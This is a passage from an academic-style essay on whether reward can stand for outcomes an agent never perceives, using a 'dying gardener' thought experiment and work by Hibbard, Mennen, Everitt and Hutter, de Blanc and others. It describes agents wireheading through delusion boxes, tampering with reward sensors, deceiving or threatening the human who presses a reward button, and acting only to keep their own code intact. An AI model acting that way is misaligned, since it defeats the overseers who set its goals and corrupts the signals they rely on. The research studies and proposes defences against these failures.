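Of the four kinds of agent that Ring and Orseau studied, only the one that seeks knowledge would avoid constant use of the box, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it has programmed itself. They suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for general artificial intelligence. Hibbard wants a solution that works for other purposes too, which seems right, because making an agent seek knowledge instead would do little to achieve its original purpose.

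Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can alter the agent's code. Under simplifying conditions, the optimal reward-based agent with a delusion box then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. The box provides maximum reward for as long as the agent survives, so this agent, unlike the dying gardener, has only its own survival left to secure.

### Utility computed from a model

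Hibbard's solution has two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history, choosing the model that best combines simplicity with fit to what has happened. It then computes utility from the model's internal states:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h)\,u(h,z)$$

Here *h* is the agent's history and *z* is one possible history of the model's internal states, so *u(h)* is an expected utility over what may be happening in the world.

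Hibbard doesn't apply this to death, but it extends easily if *z* can continue past the agent's last observation. Once the gardener has planted, its model assigns fruit a probability of 0.8 in rich soil and 0.2 in sandy soil, while the value of fruit stays at 5. This avoids having to change the scores with the soil, as was necessary when scoring the gardener's history directly.

One of Hibbard's examples shows how such an agent treats a delusion box. The environment contains a true-or-false variable, which we can picture as a lamp that is on or off. A fair coin flip resets the lamp every four steps, and its state doesn't change in between. At each step the agent bets on the lamp's state at the next step, scoring 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The agent can also override its own observations of the lamp, and this ability serves as the delusion box.

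The agent can use its training period to discover that the lamp differs from its view of the lamp. If it overrides its view for a step or two and then stops, the view returns to its earlier state. Something other than the view must have stored that information, so the agent's model has to include a lamp.

If the agent leaves its view alone, it can bet correctly on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, for an average score of (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it keeps overriding its view, it can't follow the lamp and its average falls to 0.5. An agent that scored its bets against its view of the lamp would override the view, because it could then make the view match every bet.

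| What the bet is scored against | Average without the box | Average with the box |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's view of the lamp | 0.875 | 1 |
| The lamp in the agent's model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

In a more elaborate example, the agent has to match a variable it never observes. It sees two true-or-false variables repeat a seven-step sequence. Two such variables have only four combinations, too few to distinguish seven steps, so the agent infers that there is a third variable, and its utility depends on that one. An agent can therefore have a well-defined utility for something it knows only by inference, as the gardener knows about next year's fruit.

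Hibbard explains these results by saying that agents of this kind need accurate estimates to score well, and so need to keep observing. This is true of an agent that places bets, but the gardener on its last afternoon has no more bets to place and no use for accuracy. It still gains nothing by painting fruit on a bare branch, because the history *h* includes its actions. Its model will attribute the sight of fruit to the paint, so the painted fruit won't raise P(*z* | *h*).

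Hibbard acknowledges that he gives examples, not a proof about a broad class of agents. He also notes that in a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe. It would lose nothing by using the box, though it would still gain nothing.

### Mennen's variant of AIXI

AIXI adds up the rewards it expects to receive in its future observations. Anja Heinisch (2012), in *Universal agents and utility functions*, describes an AIXI that gets a reward whenever a man called Bob pushes a button. It might do what Bob wants, but it might also threaten him, deceive him or find somebody else to push the button. She proposes replacing the sum of rewards with a utility function that assigns a number to the agent's entire history of actions and observations.

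In *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012), Alex Mennen replies that this doesn't really solve the problem, because the function still takes in only what the agent can see and do, however long the sequence of observations. Including actions helps a little, since the utility function could penalise those that look like tampering. But the penalties would have to be perfect, because the agent would exploit any gap in them.

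Mennen's alternative starts from the idea that everything that happens is determined by the agent's actions and the program the world runs on. The utility function should therefore apply to those two things. AIXI already sums over programs, so the change is easy to make. Once there is nothing more to observe, the value of a sequence of actions *y* is proportional to

$$\sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\,U(q,y)$$

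where the sum covers every program *q* that fits the history so far, and ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits.

Suppose just two programs fit everything the gardener has seen. In one, a planted sapling grows and fruits. In the other, which is two bits longer, a frost kills it. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, and their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Planting is therefore worth 4, as before. The gardener's observations are the same under both programs, but *U* assigns them different values because it applies to what the programs do after the gardener has gone.

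Heinisch answered that this is a special case of her own framework, because one can define a history's utility as the probability-weighted average of *U* over all the programs that fit it. Mennen agreed. So a utility over histories can represent a purpose about unseen things, provided someone has already worked out what each history implies about the world. Mennen's version separates the agent's values from its beliefs, while a single number for each history mixes them.

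Heinisch also objected that somebody still has to specify which combinations of programs and actions involve a delusion box. Mennen thought AIXI could handle this, because it gives weight both to programs in which things are as they appear and to programs that produce the same observations while doing something else in the background. Those weights account for the agent's uncertainty, but computing *U* still requires a way to tell whether an arbitrary program contains a fruiting tree, and Mennen's formula doesn't provide one.

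Wyeth and Hutter (2025) later made this approach rigorous in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They generalise AIXI to a broad class of utility functions over histories, which they say includes the earlier proposals by Mennen and Hibbard. They also have to choose how to value histories that end in death. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous.

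Mennen had already shown why some such condition is necessary, with an example that matters for very patient agents. In the garden version, an immortal gardener can pick the fruit in any year. Picking in year *n* is worth 1 − 1/*n*, and never picking is worth 0. Waiting another year is always slightly better, so the gardener waits for ever and ends up with nothing. Continuity rules this out. It requires that when a series of plans agrees with some plan for longer and longer, their utilities approach that plan's utility. Here the plans "wait *n* years, then pick" agree with "wait for ever" for longer and longer, but their utilities approach 1 instead of 0. A discounted sum of bounded rewards always satisfies the condition. Utility functions can express more long-run purposes than such sums can, but some of the additional ones have no best plan.

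### Describing the purpose in advance

Heinisch concedes that specifying a utility function is strictly harder than setting up a reward, because the designer has to know the function ahead of time. Someone training an agent by reward can reward it when they like the result. Everitt and Hutter add that the designer may not be able to read the agent's internal states, especially if the agent is a neural network. It is hard to assign a utility to won games without knowing which internal states represent them.

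Hibbard answers that the designer can give the agent a description to match to its model later. His example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent must learn enough about the world to recognise John Smith and determine whether he is healthy. The description might match nothing in the model, or several things, and a designer who knows nothing about the environment can't write one. Hibbard argues that using reward doesn't avoid this last problem, since anyone who sets up a signal that accurately specifies what an agent should do must already know a good deal about its environment.

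He answers the complaint that his approach needs an accurate model by saying that agents with inaccurate models have much simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. This is a fair point about accuracy, but an agent with an excellent model could still match "tree" to a photograph of a tree.

Everitt and Hutter propose a compromise in which the agent treats reward as evidence about a utility function it doesn't yet know. Without further restrictions, the agent can tamper with its rewards to make them evidence for a utility function that is easy to satisfy, and Everitt and Hutter prove that it values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser would. They therefore restrict it to actions that do not shift its expected beliefs about the utility function. In their analogy, deciding to look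 in the fridge shouldn't change how likely you think it is that there is milk inside, but seeing milk should.

They tested this in a toy world with 20 states, some of which had distorted reward sensors. The ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at the highest reward. Under most settings, the restriction left the other agent with only undistorted states to choose from. The theory so far covers a single action followed by a single reward. It also assumes that the rewards the agent expects match its beliefs about the utility function whenever its sensors work.

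All of this is a problem for designers, but it doesn't show that an agent can't have a purpose of this kind. People seem to have such purposes without anyone having specified them. Hibbard suggests that we learn a model of the world and then attach our motives to parts of it, such as our mothers.

### When the model changes

An agent that defines its purpose in terms of a model has a problem if it later replaces the model. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis* (an ontology is an account of what exists). He imagines an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them.

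Defining utility over observations would avoid the crisis, because the agent's possible observations stay the same however much its theories change. De Blanc rejects this option because the agent would again be maximising a proxy that it has an incentive to manipulate. He would rather translate the old utility function into the new model.

De Blanc demonstrates the idea with an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can tell whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's method looks for a translation between the two models so that each model can be used to predict the other's movements and observations as well as possible. A computer search matched the ends to the ends, the new second cell to the old second cell, and the new fourth cell to the old third.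 It matched the new middle cell about equally to the old second and third cells. Under this translation the right end keeps its utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as one would hope.

The right end is an easy case because the agent can recognise it by sight. If the goal had been to stand in the old second cell, the same translation would give the new second cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. The original goal doesn't determine whether the middle cell should count for half. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and notes that it would take too much computation for large models.

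He points out that humans have ontological crises too. A gardener who wants an apple tree to survive might learn that most apple trees have the branches of one variety grafted on to the roots of another. The original purpose might not settle whether a tree that regrew from the roots would be the same tree. A gardener who means to provide for the tree after dying has to decide this beforehand.

### Utilities that favour delusion

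A utility function over the world can still lead to wireheading, because an agent's sensors are part of the world. Everitt and Hutter divide the state of the world into the state of the agent's sensors and everything else, which they call the inner state. They prove that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the inner state. But they also construct a utility function over complete states that equals the sensor reading. If the chess player has lost but its sensor is stuck at 1, its utility under this function is still 1. An agent with this utility function would tamper with its sensors as readily as any reward maximiser.

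So the view needs to say which part of the world the utility depends on. It should not exclude the agent's own condition altogether, because some purposes, such as the gardener's comfort, concern that condition. Someone who takes a painkiller to be free of pain has made no mistake. Delusion is a failure only for purposes that concern something other than the agent's own condition, such as growing fruit.

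### Calling the utility "reward"

A defender of reward can accept all this and call the utility "reward". Heinisch notes that every sum of rewards is already a utility over histories. Conversely, Bowling and colleagues use a method that turns any utility over histories into rewards by giving each step the utility it adds. Before the gardener chooses, the chance of fruit is 0.1, which is worth 0.5. Planting raises this to 4, so it earns a reward of 3.5. Resting leaves it at 0.5 and adds comfort worth 1, so it earns a reward of 1. The reward for planting is 2.5 higher, the same margin as before. Both views therefore agree that some reward describes the gardener's choice.

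The remaining dispute is about how the agent treats the number it calculates. Suppose the gardener could spend its last afternoon taking a drug that gives no comfort but makes the gardener certain that the tree will fruit. After the drug, it would calculate 1 × 5 = 5, whereas planting gives only 4, so a gardener that wants the highest number will take the drug. A gardener that wants fruit will use its present beliefs to judge the drug. The drug leaves the real chance of fruit at 0.1, so it is worth 0.5, and this gardener plants. The two gardeners have the same model and compute the same function, and without the drug nobody could tell them apart by their choices.

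The same difference appears when an agent can rewrite its own utility function. Hibbard proves that an agent will never make such changes if it judges them by its current function, changes itself only for a definite gain, and has a constant discount factor and a program that the environment can't access. Heinisch concludes that an agent that judges by whatever function it will have at the end will wirehead whenever it can. The dispute isn't about whether the agent uses reinforcement learning. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) sets out design principles that remove a reinforcement learning agent's incentive to tamper with either its reward function or the information that feeds into it. Such an agent would have no more reason to take the drug than the gardener who wants fruit.

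## The view that goals are structured representations

An agent that values states of the world needs some way to recognise the states it wants. Cognitive scientists often treat a description of those states as the goal itself, and any number attached to it as a way to score outcomes. A gardener might want some tree to fruit in its garden, the sapling it planted to fruit, or a plum tree to fruit there within fifty years. If its own plum sapling fruits there in the sixth year, all three goals are met. If frost kills the sapling and a neighbour's pear tree fruits there instead, only the first goal is met.

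On this view, a goal has parts that specify what counts as success, when it must happen and under what description the agent wants it. A stream of rewards such as 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 doesn't record any of these parts. The full reward functions for the three wishes differ, because they assign different numbers to the neighbour's pear tree, but a list of numbers doesn't show what the successful cases have in common.

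### Form and meaning

Abel and Ho compare goals to sentences. Linguists distinguish a sentence's syntax, which is its form and the rules for building it, from its semantics, which is its meaning. For goals, the syntax is the notation in which an agent stores a goal and the rules for combining such notations. The semantics is the ranking of policies that the goal expresses. Reward belongs to the syntax, and a reward of 7 means nothing alone because only the proportions between rewards matter.

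Abel and Ho start from two properties of goals: they steer behaviour towards whatever is likely to achieve them, and they combine with other goals and with knowledge. Someone who wants to run the Boston marathon and avoid injury will still train, but will lengthen the runs gradually. If the runner learns that stretching prevents injuries, they will add it to their routine. Psychologists use this flexibility to tell goals from habits. For example, they let a rat learn where to find water in a maze, then move the water and see whether the rat keeps going to the old place out of habit.

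Combining goals isn't the same as combining behaviours. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that takes one path to collect a big cheese and a small blue one, and another path to collect the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the paths might send the rat straight to the big cheese, past both small ones. To collect all three, it has to combine the goals before it plans a path.

Goals can also differ in form while calling for the same behaviour. A gardener waiting for fruit might reward itself for growth. If it gets 1 for every ten centimetres a sapling grows and loses nothing when the sapling shrinks, it can do best by cutting the sapling back and letting it regrow for ever. Abel and Ho cite a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues, which shows that intermediate rewards are sure to leave the best behaviour unchanged only if they have a particular form, in which losing progress takes away the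 reward gained for it.

Abel and Ho compare eleven goal languages by what they can express. A gardener could use them as follows:

| Goal language | A gardening goal in that language | Expressive power |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | 1 for each day with fruit on the tree | The baseline |
| Distributional reward | The whole spread of possible harvests | Same as Markov reward |
| First-order logic | "There is a fruiting tree in the garden" | Same as Markov reward |
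| Average reward | As much fruit per year as possible in the long run | Greater |
| Risk-sensitive reward | A good harvest, with extra weight on bad years | Greater |
| Constrained reward | As much fruit as possible without lowering the well | Greater |
| Strict priorities | Protect the well, and use fruit only to break ties | Greater |
| Satisficing | Ten plums a year, with no interest in an eleventh | Greater |
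| Blackwell optimality | The plan that is best for every discount factor close enough to 1 | Greater |
| Temporal logic | "Water the sapling until it fruits" | Greater, and covers order in time |
| Reward programs | A scored game about growing plums | Greater, and covers order in time and composition |

Stating goals in a richer language doesn't determine what an agent's preferences are about. Abel and Ho note that in the framework of Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives only a stream of observations from the world, so what it wants must concern how it steers its observable experience. The fruit is outside the gardener's experience whatever language the gardener uses to state the goal.

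### Experiences grouped by goals

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer usually specifies the possible states of a task and then attaches rewards to them. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) proposes that an agent's goal determines both the states and the rewards. The paper takes the idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who argued that people class different objects as cups because they all serve the purpose of drinking.

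Amir and colleagues' main example is a walk to the park by one of six routes. Someone who only wants to get there can treat all six as the same, but someone who also wants coffee on the way has to separate the routes that pass a favourite café from those that don't. They call such groups *telic states*, from the Greek word for an end or purpose.

Formally, an experience is a history, and a goal *g* ranks probability distributions over experiences, as it does for Bowling and colleagues. A telic state is a set of distributions that the goal ranks equally. If Δ(*H*) is the set of all such distributions and ∼ means "equally good under *g*", the telic states are the groups into which the goal divides them:

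$$S_g = \Delta(H)/\sim_g$$

For example, if a gardener's goal is to see fruit, then watering with a can and watering with a hose belong to the same telic state when they are equally likely to lead to her seeing it. Because exact equality is rare, Amir and colleagues let the agent ignore small differences, but this makes telic states less clearly separated than the definition suggests. With a tolerance of 0.05, a chance of 0.80 counts as equal to 0.76, and 0.76 as equal to 0.72, but 0.80 does not count as equal to 0.72.

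The agent learns by changing its policy until the experiences it produces resemble those in the telic state it wants. A remote goal may give it too little guidance. At the start of a chess game, checkmate is too many moves away to plan for, so Amir and colleagues recommend a closer goal, such as controlling the centre. Their algorithm inserts an intermediate telic state whenever the desired one is too far from the agent's current behaviour. They predict that agents using telic states would learn long sequences of subtasks faster than agents that rely on reward.

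This could help a patient gardener, who might aim for a healthy sapling by autumn. But it doesn't help the dying gardener, whose experiences are the same whether or not the tree fruits. A goal that divides up experiences can't distinguish those two outcomes, however finely it divides them.

### Goals as programs

Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, studied goals that people invent for themselves. They put participants in a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and asked each to devise a single-player game with a scoring system. The researchers translated the 98 usable games by hand into a small programming language. Every program specifies how to play and how to score, and may also specify how to prepare the room and when the game ends.

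A gardening game in this form might start with an empty flower bed, give 5 points for the first plum on any tree growing there, and end if somebody paves the bed. The program turns a record of what happened into a score.

The participants' games shared many parts. The five most common structures accounted for 47.5 per cent of all occurrences, while half of the 126 distinct structures appeared only once. The games also reflected knowledge of how objects behave. Several participants stacked blocks, but nobody proposed stacking balls.

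Davidson and colleagues then built a model to generate new games. It learned to score programs by comparing the human games with randomly corrupted versions, and it searched for programs that scored well and differed from one another. A new group of 100 people rated human and generated games without knowing which were which. When the generated games were of the same general types as the human ones, the researchers found no significant difference on any of seven ratings, including fun, creativity and human likeness. Generated games of types that no participant had invented seemed less understandable, less fun and less human. (The raters often disagreed with one another.)

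These results support the claim that people build goals from reusable parts. They are weaker evidence that people store goals as programs, because the researchers wrote the programs and told participants to include scores. Davidson and colleagues doubt that "I want to do well in school" has an obvious program. Many wishes about what happens after one's death, such as that one's children have good lives, are at least as vague.

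These programs compute a score from a record of the room's states and the player's actions, so the player does not have to be present when they run. This makes them useful for the case of the dying gardener.

### The gardener's purpose as a machine

Davidson and colleagues based their program interpreter on the reward machine, an automaton that keeps track of past events. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) illustrate it in *Reward Machines* with a robot that has to deliver coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in a state that means "no coffee yet" and moves to another when the robot picks up the coffee. If the robot then reaches the office, the machine outputs a reward of 1 and the task ends. If the robot steps on a decoration, the task ends with no reward. Entering the office can therefore earn 1 or 0, depending on the machine's state.

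The gardener's purpose fits the same format:

| Machine's state | Event in the garden | Next state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tree | A sapling takes root | Growing | 0 |
| Growing | Frost kills the sapling | No tree | 0 |
| Growing | The tree fruits | Achieved | 5 |
| No tree or growing | Somebody paves the garden | Failed | 0 |

None of these events involves the gardener. To evaluate planting, the gardener imagines running the machine on each way the garden might develop. The expected output is 4 for planting and 0.5 for resting, as in the original choice, but these figures now come from a condition on how the world unfolds.

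This works only if events in the garden can still change the machine's state after the gardener dies. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe these as events the agent can detect, although in their definition the labels depend on the environment's states. If the machine responded only to what the gardener detects, it would stop at "growing" and never output 5.

Temporal logic offers a more compact notation. It adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, so that a formula is true or false of a whole course of events. The gardener's purpose is "eventually, a tree fruits here", or, more strictly, "nobody paves the garden until a tree fruits here". *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* gives a true formula the value 1 and a false one the value 0, so a policy's score is its probability of making the formula true. Planting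 scores 0.8 and resting 0.1.

Many of these formulas can be turned into reward machines. *Skill Machines* (2022) describes a conversion that gives a reward of 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, but it assumes that actions have predictable effects, so that maximising reward also maximises the chance of success. Without this assumption, discounting can mean that the choice with the highest expected reward is not the one most likely to succeed. Suppose a slow variety of plum has a 0.9 chance of fruiting in its 40th year, and a fast variety has a 0.2 chance of fruiting next year. With a reward of 1 for fruit and a discount factor of 0.95, the expected reward is 0.12 for the slow variety and 0.19 for the fast one, even though the slow variety is more likely to satisfy the formula "eventually, a tree fruits here".

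A reward machine can give a reward of 5 for plums and 3 for pears, which a formula can't do because it is only true or false. But a reward machine has finitely many states, so it can't count past harvests without limit, and its standard form can't represent rewards that vary at random. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends reward machines to random rewards. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms* compares 17 formats and concludes that none is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current methods.

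A formula also omits how much the goal matters. "Eventually, a tree fruits here" favours planting even if planting raises the chance of fruit only from 0.1 to 0.101. The formula can specify what the gardener wants, but to decide whether planting is worth an afternoon's comfort, the gardener also needs numerical values for fruit and comfort, such as 5 and 1.

### Learning a goal and pursuing it

A *goal-conditioned policy* takes a goal as an extra input, so one learned policy can serve many goals. A gardener with such a policy would fetch water when given the goal "wet soil" and a spade when given "loose soil". The agent in *CURIOUS* (2018) learns several families of goals this way and practises those on which its performance is changing fastest. It spends less time on impossible goals and returns to skills it has begun to forget.

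A goal that can be achieved only after the agent's death would look impossible to this agent. The agent would never register a success, so it would measure no progress and would practise something else. It could still learn to grow trees that fruit within its lifetime, and then use the same policy on a tree that will fruit after its death.

The distinction in *Two notions of a goal* between target states and success metrics helps explain how this is possible. A success metric guides learning: the agent estimates how much value different states lead to and revises its estimates as signals arrive. It then acts to reach the target states it has learned to value. If training stops, the targets stay fixed and the agent keeps pursuing them. An agent that keeps learning revises its estimates while it acts, and the post argues that it needs a metric to decide when to stop pursuing the best option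 it knows and explore others. The author later clarified that the metric measures success from the agent's own perspective, not that of somebody trying to control it.

The post treats a reward signal as evidence of value, much as signals from the eyes are evidence of distance. So an outcome could be valuable to an agent even if the agent never received a signal of it. A gardener might learn to value fruit by eating plums in earlier summers, and then aim to grow fruit they won't live to taste. They needed the earlier signals to acquire this goal, but no later signal can correct them if they are wrong about the value of the later fruit.

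### Planning without reward

Thomas Ringstrom and Paul Schrater remove reward from the planning equations altogether in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*. They describe a task with two functions. One, *f*<sub>g</sub>, is the probability that an action in a given state achieves the goal. The other, *f*<sub>c</sub>, is the probability that it breaks no constraint. The agent then maximises κ, its overall chance of success:

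$$\kappa(x) = \max_a \Big[ f_g f_c + (1-f_g) f_c \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a)\,\kappa(x') \Big]$$

The first term covers succeeding now without breaking a constraint. The second covers neither succeeding nor breaking a constraint now, moving to some new state *x′*, and succeeding later. If several actions are equally likely to succeed, the agent picks the fastest.

Suppose that each year a planted sapling has a 0.2 chance of fruiting, a 0.05 chance of dying and a 0.75 chance of surviving without fruit. The probability that it eventually fruits, κ, satisfies κ = 0.2 + 0.75κ, so κ = 0.8. The equation still applies after the gardener's death, when the only "action" is to do nothing. There is no constraint to break and no discount factor, so fruit in the thirtieth year counts as much as fruit in the third.

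The method also records when and where a plan is likely to succeed or fail. Ringstrom and Schrater's example is a honey badger that must find a key and bring honey and flowers to a friend while drinking enough to stay alive. Its best plan succeeds with probability 0.3 and breaks a constraint with probability 0.7. An expected reward would hide these probabilities. If the reward were 10 for success and −3 for failure, the plan's expected reward would be 0.9, the same as a certain reward of 0.9. The agent can also use the records to join plans together, since the possible endings of one plan are the possible beginnings of the next. However, the search for a plan can grow exponentially with the plan's length.

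The equation for κ has the same form as the equation in the Markov Reward Theorem, with *f*<sub>g</sub>*f*<sub>c</sub> as the reward and (1 − *f*<sub>g</sub>)*f*<sub>c</sub> as a discount that varies between transitions. An observer can therefore describe the agent's main aim as maximising a sum of rewards, even though the agent needs no reward signal.

Ringstrom and Schrater's deeper objection is that a reward function doesn't explain why anything is worth pursuing. *Reward is not Necessary* (Ringstrom, 2022) proposes that an agent choose its goals by their effect on its *empowerment*, which measures how much its actions can influence its future. A key is valuable to such an agent because it opens doors. The agent also avoids dying, because death would end its control over its body and its surroundings.

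Ringstrom's method of choosing goals gives the dying gardener no reason to plant. After its death the gardener has no actions to choose from, so its empowerment is then zero whether it planted or rested. Ringstrom's equations can find the best way to produce fruit once the gardener has that goal, but his method wouldn't select the goal in the first place.

### What the structure adds

A program that outputs reward is still a reward function. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that any task with a reward machine is equivalent to an ordinary task in which the machine's state is part of the environment's state, and every policy earns the same return in both. So the structure doesn't affect whether some reward describes the gardener's choice, though it does affect what an agent can do with its goal.

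One benefit is that the agent can recognise when it has finished or failed. In the gardener's machine, an output of 0 can accompany a new sapling, a dead one or a paved garden, and only the machine's state distinguishes these cases. A living gardener who sees the paving can drop the goal and choose another. An ordinary reward function would also lead it to stop work, since nothing it did would bring more reward, but wouldn't identify the goal as failed. The dying gardener can't use this information because it will die before the outcome is settled.

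Structure also makes goals easier to combine. Suppose a gardening agent wants a tree and a wall to shelter it, and neither is any use alone. If the agent adds a reward of 1 for the tree to a reward of 1 for the wall, a guaranteed tree with no wall is worth 1, while a 40 per cent chance of getting both (and otherwise nothing) is worth only 0.8. Under the goal "tree and wall", the first option is worth 0 and the second 0.4, so the ranking is reversed. A designer could write a new reward for the pair, but a logical notation lets the designer build the combined goal from its parts. This is useful for any agent with several aims, whether or not it expects to outlive those aims.

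An after-death goal needs none of this structure. A bare list that assigned 5 to every world in which a tree fruits and 0 to every other world would be enough to make planting the better choice. The goal must, however, apply to events after the agent's death, and the telic states of Amir and colleagues do not, even though they have plenty of structure.

Structure matters more if the gardener can pass the goal on to somebody else. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines the argument that agents will tend to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future versions also pursue it. A dying agent has no future versions but may have a successor. Suppose the gardener asks its neighbour to water the sapling every week. If the sapling dies, the instruction is useless. If the gardener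 instead asks the neighbour to see that a tree fruits in the garden, the neighbour can plant another. If the second sapling also has a 0.8 chance of fruiting, the overall chance of fruit rises from 0.8 to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. The neighbour couldn't have worked out what to do from a record of the gardener's past rewards, and nobody could write out or read a list of all possible worlds.

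## Whether reward can stand for an outcome the agent never perceives

No matter how an agent writes down its goal, it can maximise received reward only if it receives some signal, and some outcomes give it none. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of Alice, a donor who pays to prevent malaria in Africa and usually never sees the person she saves. A defender of reward can reply that Alice could compute her reward from her beliefs, as the good she expects her money to do.

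### Paying the agent its own expectation

Let *s* be the state of the world, *R(s)* what that state is worth, and *h* the agent's history. The belief-computed reward is the worth the agent expects, given everything it has seen and done:

$$\hat r(h) = E[R(s)\mid h]$$

*Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes an agent that can't tell which state it is in and keeps a probability for each one. Its reward is the average of the states' rewards, weighted by those probabilities. This is a standard device for planning under uncertainty.

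The dying gardener can use the same device if it receives the fruit's expected value as reward only once, at its last step, because receiving it every hour would count the same fruit many times. Suppose that after planting, the gardener looks at the sapling's roots. There is a 0.6 chance that they look healthy, in which case the chance of fruit is 0.9 and the reward is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. There is a 0.4 chance that they look damaged, in which case the chance of fruit is 0.65 and the reward is 0.65 × 5 = 3.25. Before looking, the gardener expects a reward of 0.6 × 4.5 + 0.4 × 3.25 = 4, which equals the fruit's expected value at that point.

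This is no accident of the numbers. For any policy π, averaging the expectation over everything the agent might learn gives back the original expectation:

$$\sum_h P(h\mid \pi)\,E[R(s)\mid h] = E[R(s)\mid \pi]$$

The equation holds at each step, so it also holds for a discounted sum over many steps. An agent whose reward is computed from its beliefs therefore ranks policies exactly as it would if it counted the unseen outcome. Planting still has a value of 4 and resting 1.5, so the gardener still plants.

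So the gardener has a number while it is alive that leads it to make the right choice. The number even counts as received in one of the senses that Bowling and colleagues distinguish, since the agent can work it out from its observations, as long as it has beliefs to work with. But it can't surprise the agent, as we normally expect a received reward to be able to do. If the soil is really sandy and the chance of fruit is 0.2, a gardener that believes the chance is 0.8 will still receive a reward of 4 and die without discovering its mistake. The calculation also needs the value of fruit, 5, as an input. An agent must already value something in the world before it can reward itself for expecting it, which suggests that the utility over the world comes first and the reward is derived from it.

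### The regret that disappears

Kosoy accepts that the construction preserves expected utility but points out that it doesn't preserve *Bayesian regret*. Bayesian regret is the gap between what an agent can expect to achieve and what a reference agent would achieve if it knew the true environment from the start.

Suppose the gardener has two seeds and time to plant only one. One seed is fertile, and each is equally likely to be the fertile one. The fertile seed has a 0.8 chance of producing fruit, and the other cannot produce any. Assume that no other tree can grow in this garden, and ignore comfort for now. The gardener can expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 5 = 2 from either seed. A gardener that knew which seed was fertile would plant it and expect 4, so the regret is 2.

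When the reward is computed from beliefs, the history "planted the left seed" earns 2 whether or not the left seed is fertile, because the formula includes the ordinary gardener's uncertainty. The informed gardener plants the right seed and still scores 2. Kosoy describes the reference agent as acting on its knowledge of the environment but having to pretend it lacks that knowledge when it computes the reward.

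| | Worth of the expected fruit | Belief-computed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gardener that must guess | 2 | 2 |
| Gardener that knows the fertile seed | 4 | 2 |
| Regret | 2 | 0 |

An agent whose reward is computed from its beliefs can still have a reason to learn. Suppose the gardener can find out which seed is fertile by dropping the seeds in water, but doing so reduces comfort by 0.5. Testing and then planting the fertile seed is worth 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 by either measure, so the gardener tests. Kaelbling and colleagues give the general rule that information is worth gathering when it improves the agent's prospects by more than the agent loses in gathering it.

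Belief-computed reward makes the benchmark wrong. The informed gardener should skip the test and get 4. But it does better under this reward if it runs the test, because its planting scores only 2 until the seeds have been in the water. It loses 0.5 by confirming something it already knows, and the measured regret is 0 when the true regret is 0.5.

Researchers often judge a learning algorithm by whether its regret shrinks towards zero as the agent becomes more patient. But zero regret by the belief-computed measure doesn't show that an agent has learned, because a gardener could reach it without ever finding out which seeds grow. The belief-computed reward is also usually a more complicated function than the original, and Kosoy warns that a general-purpose learning algorithm might need much more computation to handle it.

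### Rewards that leave no trace

Sometimes the regret is real and nothing can reduce it. Kosoy's simplest example has three states and two actions, and the agent makes the same observation whatever happens. The starting state has a reward of ½, the good state 1 and the bad state 0. The agent knows these rewards but not which action leads to which state. Either the first action always leads to the good state and the second to the bad one, or the reverse.

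No mistake in this world is permanent, since the agent can move to the good state at any time by taking the correct action. But it can never discover which action is correct. If the two possibilities are equally likely and the discount factor is 0.9, every policy has an expected return of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. An agent that knows the correct action expects 0.5 at the first step and gets 1 at every later step, for a return of 0.5 + 9 = 9.5. The regret is therefore 4.5. Raising the discount factor doesn't help, because the uninformed agent loses an expected 0.5 at every step after the first. The reward computed from its beliefs is 0.5 at every step under every policy, so regret measured by that reward is zero.

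Kosoy argues that this reward is unobservable as well as unperceived, meaning that no experiment could provide evidence about it. By contrast, somebody can check on the health of people in Africa. The example is more like Alice caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose condition makes no difference to how the world behaves.

Later work on *monitored Markov decision processes* studies hidden rewards more generally. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, including Bowling, 2025) separates the environment, which always generates a reward, from a monitor, which either reveals it to the agent or hides it. For example, if a human supervisor leaves the room, the agent stops seeing rewards but its task stays the same. This framework in effect drops the word "received" from the reward hypothesis, because the agent aims to maximise the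 rewards that the environment generates, whether or not the agent sees them.

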